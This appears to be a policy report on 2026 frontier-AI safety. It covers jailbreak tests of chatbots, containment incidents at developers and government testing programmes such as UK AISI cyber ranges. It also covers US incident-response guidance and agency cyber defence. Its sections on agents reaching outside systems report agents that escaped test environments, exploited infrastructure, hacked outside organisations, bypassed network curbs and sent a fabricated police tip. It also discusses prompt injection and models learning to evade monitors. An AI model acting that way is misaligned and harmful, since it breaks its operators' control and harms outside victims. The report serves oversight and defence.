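Anthropic objected mainly that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Without that comparison, the test cannot show how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could already do, which weakens one of GAO's main claims. GAO accepted that the information was not new but argued that the chatbots had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. However, it also said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to produce statistically significant results or to rank the chatbots.

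The companies also said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company verified this, and replaying old requests does not show how the new model would respond to an attacker who adapted to it.

GAO and UK AISI both found that a determined tester could get past the safeguards. GAO's tests covered bombs and the electricity grid, not biology, where developers have made the clearest progress. GAO's 12 hours can't be compared with UK AISI's seven, because GAO timed how long it took to make a plan, while UK AISI timed how long it took to find a general method for bypassing safeguards.

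In late 2025, researchers from CCDH and CNN posed as teenagers planning violence and asked ten chatbots about weapons and targets. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Such large differences between products available at the same time support UK AISI's view that company effort matters most.

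### Agents that reached outside systems

A model is most dangerous when its developer tests it with reduced safeguards, and the developer depends on containment to keep it away from real targets. In 2026, containment failed at several companies.

OpenAI's case is the best documented. In July, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several of its models with reduced safeguards. The main model was an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and then compromised Hugging Face systems.

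OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, two outside research organisations published an analysis that OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and that the company missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. So both isolation and management failed. Stronger isolation might have contained the models, but so might a rule that somebody had to investigate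 the first escape before testing continued.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the goals its developer intends. Security determines whether an agent can leave its test environment, while alignment affects whether it tries. If a developer fixes only the security flaws, the agent will still look for others, and relying on alignment alone requires the agent to behave well every time.

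According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case. If it is right, OpenAI monitored its customers' use of its models more closely than it monitored some of its own experiments, even though the experiments used a more dangerous configuration.

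On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic mainly blamed the software around the models and operational mistakes. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines were connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Malicious software from one test ended up on 15 outside systems.

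Meta and Google disclosed cases that arose at Irregular, the testing contractor whose employees co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Specialist contractors can bring skills that a developer lacks, but if several developers send their models to the same contractor, one weak test environment can expose them all.

The fullest public tally is in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, where an executive at Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. He estimates that the true number is probably over 80. About half reached an outside party, and the affected systems included Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. Mitiga sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

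Some of these incidents took months to detect or confirm. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had caused in May. Developers report only what they have found, so any count of incidents is a minimum. A company that searches its old logs thoroughly will also appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't search them.

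### What the developers changed

In its technical report, OpenAI planned to restrict network access across its research systems, run agents in more confined environments and run regular automated tests of its defences. It also planned to centralise its incident response and to monitor its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working. This monitoring may reveal that an agent intends to leave its environment before it does so, but only if the written reasoning reflects what the agent is going to do.

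OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

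On 20 September, after OpenAI's first pause, an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Pausing sets back a company in a close race, so it is better evidence of concern than a written promise. The escape suggests that OpenAI's new controls were incomplete or not yet installed everywhere.

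### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling such events. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be implicit, but they must set the limits of the task or keep humans in charge. An event can be an incident even if it affects no one outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

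An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident can also involve no hacking, such as the agencies' examples of an agent that moves physical machinery or makes a payment without authorisation.

The definition depends heavily on the word "uninstructed". If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not regard those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. Whether a leak of private data counts could therefore depend on why the agent caused it, which investigators may need weeks to find out.

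OpenAI's July breach clearly fits the definition, but Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. If a tester tells a model to attack the machines in an offline simulation, and some of those machines turn out to be real, the model has arguably followed its instructions. But the agencies' definition includes agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error, and an operator who describes a simulation implicitly puts real companies off limits.

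The agencies arrange the ten practices in five stages. The National Law Review summarises all ten, and the table gives examples from each stage.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need; rehearse incidents; start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Securing the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the host computer and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
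| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve the weights and records; stop the agent automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warn everyone whose systems the agent compromised; share near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA |

Much of this is established cybersecurity practice, and the agencies link many of the steps to NIST's existing framework. The main change is that they advise developers to assume their own agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the system that monitors it. They also suggest that people verify the important facts of an incident and that models from a different family cross-check those facts, since a related model might share the same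 faults.

The advice on recovery addresses a problem specific to AI. If an agent misbehaves during training and the penalty depends on a monitor noticing, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour. The agencies call for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the misbehaviour nor make it harder to detect in future.

The Mitiga executive argues that the practices serve developers better than their victims. None of the organisations he lists as affected was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He also objects that the document's monitoring advice omits the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act on other companies' systems. The omission matters because an outside company cannot see the agent's reasoning and has to rely on its own records.

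Developers face no penalty for ignoring the practices, though they must still meet any reporting duties under other laws. A National Law Review article from a law firm predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Courts and insurers may use them that way.

### Who led and who followed

Developers led in safeguarding and containment because they had the models and customers and experienced the failures themselves. They built the filters that made biological misuse harder, and they were the first to run large numbers of highly capable agents. Government bodies have still produced some of the best public evidence on whether safeguards work, UK AISI with the developers' cooperation and GAO without it.

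Developers were ahead of governments in containing agents, but they started from a low standard. Some of the failures in 2026 involved familiar security tasks, such as separating a test system from the internet, limiting access and following up warnings. Governments had published advice on these tasks for years. The companies knew far more than governments about how agents behave, but they did not always carry out this basic work.

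The federal guidance came after the failures, but work on it had started earlier. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked for AI to be included in incident response, according to ExecutiveGov. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The agencies also drew on CAISSI's experience of testing models securely and on comments from a NIST consortium group that works on containing agents. The July breach therefore cannot explain all of the guidance. But several of the recommendations, including stricter network limits, monitoring of agents' reasoning and rehearsed responses, resemble changes OpenAI had announced in August.

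The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* relays CyberScoop's assessment that this was the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which developers test models. NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response guide to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, the government depends on developers to recognise and report incidents. Under the October definition, the escapes that OpenAI overlooked before July could have counted as control incidents even though they had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. The government would have learned of them through a voluntary reporting system only if OpenAI had understood their importance and chosen to share them.

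## Government testing of frontier models

A government that tests models itself can learn what they can do without waiting for a developer to report an incident. But UK AISI and CAISI can test a model before launch only if the developer agrees. Since summer 2026, the NSA has helped lead a separate American programme whose methods are secret.

### How a test works

Testing begins with an agreement between the government and the developer. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), who then led UK AISI, lists the British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each of which includes a commitment to work with UK AISI. UK AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data.

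In the United States, CAISI (as CAISSI was then called) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the new ones brought the total to five developers.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model, ideally early enough to fix any problems they find before launch. It often reduces the safeguards for tests of what the model can do, which can reveal abilities that an ordinary customer might never reach. It has to leave them on for tests of the safeguards themselves, such as UK AISI's search for universal jailbreaks.

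American agencies can also test models in classified facilities. Experts on AI and national security from across government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The simplest cybersecurity tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must exploit a flaw to find hidden text. In April 2026, the leading models had similar average success rates on UK AISI's hardest puzzles, with 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that involved working out how a program functioned without its source code. UK AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours.

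*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and gave little sense of how defenders monitor a network. UK AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and realistic layouts.

Testers also have to decide what to grade. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that a test of an agent that books flights could miss a serious mistake along the way if it checked only the final booking. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in such simple cases.

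Government testers tell the developer what they found. Beaumont reports that UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. The developer decides what to fix, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order it to change a model or delay a launch.

Publication is the last step and is optional. UK AISI publishes some results, and developers describe others in the system cards they release with new models. CAISI also published assessments until June 2026.

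### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps without human help. In such an attack, an intruder typically has to find other machines, obtain passwords and use them to get further into the network. The range has planted weaknesses, so there is always a way to complete the attack.

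A long chain like this is much harder to complete than its individual steps. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of its attempts, compared with 19% for a model that succeeds at 95% of steps and 72% for one that succeeds at 99%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step, but they show why a modest improvement in reliability can suddenly produce a model that finishes the whole attack.

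Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of UK AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two developers had reached this level within weeks of each other, so the ability probably did not come from one company's unusual method.

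UK AISI concluded from the first result only that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The result provided little evidence about networks with good security, because UK AISI's ranges at the time had no defenders responding to the attack and a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

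### Zero Energy

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Its builders left no deliberate way into the network, which has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that detects attacks on individual computers.

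UK AISI gave the model an objective and a computer on the network, but no login details. The model had to take control of the Windows systems in the research area by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) report the results, which were published on 1 December 2026.

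| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. The "just over five hours" cited in news reports about GPT-6.2 Astra is the time its fastest run took, at a cost of about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

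GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that it could solve this network most of the time, but they do not prove that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

The models also formed hypotheses about how the services worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

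Some features of the test made the attack easier. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they did not first have to break into an outward-facing machine. No security team was watching, and UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The company also had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

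The models might also have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide, according to Help Net Security. UK AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, but it does not mean that they would do at least as well against a real company with alert defenders.

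Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He did not take the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Two models now succeed every time, so UK AISI can use the range to compare them only on speed and cost. It plans a version with better isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. It also expects to test other developers' models.

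Government testers also have to contain the agents they test. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing. It ran all the Zero Energy tests without an internet connection.

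### Money and staff

UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, by its own figures. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISI has an annual appropriation of $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

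Press reports disagree about the size of the funding gap because some count the loan and others don't. UK AISI's budget is about $88 million at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. The Associated Press compares that with the $10 million appropriation and puts CAISSI's funding at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer includes the loan and gives UK AISI almost six times as much as CAISSI. The Associated Press ratio is a better guide to the funding CAISSI can expect each year, since the loan is temporary.

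Both ratios compare organisations rather than countries, so they leave out whatever the NSA spends on testing, which is not public. UK AISI's budget also covers work other than testing, such as research on safeguards and grants to outside scientists. Transformer's staffing comparison, in which UK AISI has more than three times as many people, has the same limitation.

Money does not explain all of the difference. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI has closer ties to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Beaumont, whom Henry de Zoete has since succeeded, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ.

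### CAISSI's year

In April 2026, CAISSI hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed him after four days, and Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, then became acting director and still had both jobs in November.

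Testing continued through the first of these changes. In May, the centre signed its three new agreements, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the web page about the agreements without explanation. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. By August, members of Congress were asking why.

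CAISI also had little influence when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It appears to have tested the model concerned only days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But nobody in government had a legal duty to consider CAISI's views, and Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between senior officials and business leaders.

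In November, two former officials speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The officials' account fits the earlier report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

In late June, the House Science Committee worked on a bill that would write the centre's existing functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But the White House removed Burns without cutting the budget, so more money alone would not protect the centre's independence.

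### Classified testing

The NSA's role comes from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for testing them. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role, and Section 3 does not mention CAISI.

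Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. The government can then have up to 30 days of voluntary access to a covered model before it goes to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The main candidates are companies that run critical infrastructure.

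Because this access comes before the release to partners, the government may see a model much earlier than the public does. However, the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not meet the definition even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The administration finished the framework by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA wants access to "all" models, which a voluntary programme cannot guarantee.

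In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, nobody outside the process can notice. A flawed threshold could leave out a dangerous model or subject a harmless one to unnecessary review.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about how the work is divided. Several agencies develop the benchmark together, and the director's "determination" could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. The objection holds if the determination covers both and is weaker if it covers only one. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which reading the agencies use.

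The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The assessors would not be fully independent of the government, since the Defense Department funds their work and the NSA is part of that department, but they could still catch technical errors.

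### The argument over secrecy

The administration has only partly defended its approach in public. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The same reasoning can support delaying publication of test results, because an early report that a model can break into a widely used product could help attackers before the product's maker has fixed the flaw.

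There are also good reasons to hide the test itself. Developers could train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score would overstate its general ability. If the NSA used its own attack techniques in the benchmark, publishing it would reveal them to foreign intelligence services.

Central direction has some practical advantages. An office closer to the president might settle disputes faster and make technical findings harder to ignore. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven senior officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, and the testing centre was not among the main participants. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

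Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice also argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security issue and neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions publicly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

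The case for secrecy is much stronger for test questions and unrepaired flaws than for everything else. The administration could publish the number of models tested, the rules for taking part and the criteria for trusted partners without helping an attacker. UK AISI's Zero Energy report shows that a government can also publish detailed results. The company in the report is fictional, so the report does not expose a real organisation's network.

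### Washington's control over British access

UK AISI publishes more than CAISSI, but its access to American models is less certain. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. That week, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, as Kelly recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

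Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain US organisations. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had then reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the first press report and the report of the reversal. The actual interruption may therefore have been longer.

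Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that UK AISI could test the latest generation of models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI, at least, continued to share new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI would need new legislation to compel access. Even with that legislation, Britain could face the kind of delay the EU faced with Mythos.

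### Where public testers match developers

Government testers can match developers at finding weaknesses in safeguards and measuring cyber capabilities. UK AISI repeatedly found flaws that developers had missed or not yet fixed. It had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. Governments, companies and academics use its testing software.

Government testers are better placed than developers to compare models from different companies. A developer can test a rival's public product but cannot expect to receive a version without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute can give several companies' models the same task under the same conditions, and it has no product to promote. It can also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's knowledge of real attacks and defences.

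CAISI's performance is harder to judge because it no longer publishes its assessments. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses but mention none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI contributed more, although CAISI may have found problems that were classified or that the developers chose not to credit. The NSA probably knows more than any developer about how states attack computer networks, but public evidence can't establish whether it has used that knowledge to build a better test.

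Developers have a clear lead in continuous testing. They can examine a model throughout its training, compare many versions and see how customers use it after release. A government tester usually studies the version the developer provides, and later changes to the model can make the findings out of date. The tester also relies on the developer to explain how the model works and turn off its safeguards.

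Agencies also have limited time to test a model before its release. Twelve Zero Energy runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would take less than eight days, even one after another, so an agency with 30 days could easily repeat the test on a new model. But if the model solved every run, the agency could not build a replacement test in that time, since Zero Energy took five months to build.

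## How governments secure their own systems

Governments use frontier models as well as test them, and attackers can use similar models against government networks. The agencies that run those networks, such as tax offices and health services, are responsible for most of the defence, but they have far less AI expertise than UK AISI or the NSA. In April 2026, Kertai and Castro argued in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* that the US government had concentrated on protecting AI systems and had taken relatively few steps against attackers who use AI to find flaws in existing software.

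### Running a frontier model in an agency

Before an agency can use a frontier model, it has to approve the service that provides it. Developers usually sell access to their models over the internet, so the agency's documents pass through computers that somebody else controls. In the United States, a federal programme called FedRAMP sets security requirements for the cloud services agencies use. Approval has to be ongoing, because researchers and attackers keep finding new flaws. On 16 June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on detecting, fixing and reporting flaws would become mandatory by 7 December.

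The agency then has to decide which data the model may see. A model can repeat anything it reads, so a model on an unclassified system must not receive secret documents. To use a model with secret documents, the agency needs a separate copy on a classified network, with no route back to the public service. Even within a single level of classification, a model that can search every file in a department could summarise personnel records for a clerk who has no right to open them. The system therefore has to check each user's permissions before the model retrieves a file.

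Agents need tighter limits because they act as well as answer. An agent that sorts benefit claims, for example, must read each claim and recommend a decision, but it doesn't need to change payments or send email. A claimant might hide instructions in an uploaded document, and the agent might obey them. If the agent cannot change payments, the claimant gains much less, and an official who reviews the recommendation may spot the trick.

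The agency also needs a record of what the agent did, for whom and with which files, stored where the agent cannot alter it. Somebody has to watch that record for unusual behaviour, such as a claims agent that suddenly opens thousands of unrelated files.

American agencies have had official advice on much of this since at least late 2025. Kertai and Castro describe a report from CISA and the NSA that recommended continuous monitoring, human oversight and rigorous testing of AI systems in government operations. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on national security uses of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he told national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

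Those two instructions are in tension. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so an agency cannot get a fully controllable model by switching suppliers. It has to rely on permissions, isolation and monitoring, and each new group of users adds accounts to manage. The memorandum is good evidence of what the White House wanted, but not of how many agencies had these controls in place.

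### The Medicare portal case

An AI agent can also reach the systems of a government that never chose to use it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files through the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it in September, two to four months after the agent opened the files.

OpenAI was in a better position to notice because the agent was its own, and it could in principle record every request the agent made and the reasoning it wrote down. But a record helps only if somebody reads it or an automatic alarm flags the important entry. OpenAI missed other warning signs in the same period, before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

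The Australian government had less information. A website operator sees requests from internet addresses, and an agent's requests can look like those of a person or an ordinary program. However, the operator only needs to detect that someone has opened a non-public file without permission, and it can check for that in the same way whether or not the visitor is an AI model. If the government first learned of the access from the September warning, its own monitoring had missed access it could have detected in June.

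Late warnings also affect how long an agency should keep its logs. An agency that deletes them after 60 days could not reconstruct an intrusion it heard about three months later, and might never find out which files the intruder had opened. The October practices advise developers to warn affected organisations, but an agency that relies on those warnings will learn of an intrusion late if the developer is slow to send one.

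### Orders to civilian agencies

On 2 June, Trump had ordered a broader effort to defend American systems, in the same executive order that set up the NSA's classified benchmark. The Congressional Research Service lists the tasks and their due dates.

| Task | Lead | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
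| Prioritise the defence of military systems | Defense Department | 2 July |
| Issue directives for civilian systems; expand AI-enabled defences; extend tools to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that find flaws | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 2 July |
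| Widen hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

Some of these tasks are too vague for outsiders to check. The White House told the first two bodies to take "appropriate and expeditious action" but didn't name a measure or a target. The directives and the clearinghouse are easier to judge because both produced something public.

CISA (2026) acted first, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the order. The directive updated and combined two earlier directives on repairing software flaws. CISA had probably prepared much of it before Trump signed the order, since eight days is very little time to write binding rules for the whole civilian government.

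Under the directive, agencies rank flaws by four factors listed in FedRAMP's notice: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, and how much damage it could do. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and can leave the least dangerous until later. CISA gave them 180 days to meet the new deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov. That period ends on 7 December, which is also FedRAMP's deadline for cloud services.

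Agencies need a way to rank flaws because AI tools have helped researchers find so many. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). By then, researchers had registered roughly 95,000 flaws across all products that year, and CISA had listed only about 200 as known to have been exploited. An agency that treated all 95,000 as equally urgent would spend most of its time on flaws that attackers weren't using.

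CISA was already using its new powers in November. On 9 November, it added a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, to its list of exploited flaws and gave agencies three days to fix it. On some systems, the flaw let anyone log in to certain accounts by typing a long enough password. The deadline alone does not show how many agencies met it.

A short patching deadline can still start too late. In October, attackers exploited two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites and the control pages of some firewalls. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before PHP's maintainers released a fix, and CISA listed the flaws on 26 October. An agency given three days from that listing could have met the deadline and still patched 12 days after the first recorded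 attempt.

By the day of the listing, attackers had taken full control of 24 firewalls in four countries, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which discovered the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' computers but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. In tests by Hacktron, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, frontier models adapted the attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried failed. This result suggests why agencies may soon have less time to respond.

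### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The White House opened the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that an earlier draft of the order had set a longer deadline of 90 days, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The Treasury runs Gold Eagle with CISA and the Defense Department.

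Researchers and companies report flaws to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Software analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to the university's CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can work with the product's maker before anyone publishes the flaw. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would also help prioritise and fix flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

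Duplicate reports need to be sorted out. OpenSSH's developers reported several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then discovered it independently. Without coordination, a volunteer who maintains a popular program may have to read the same report many times. Repeated discovery also means that an attacker may find the flaw while the maintainer is still working through the reports.

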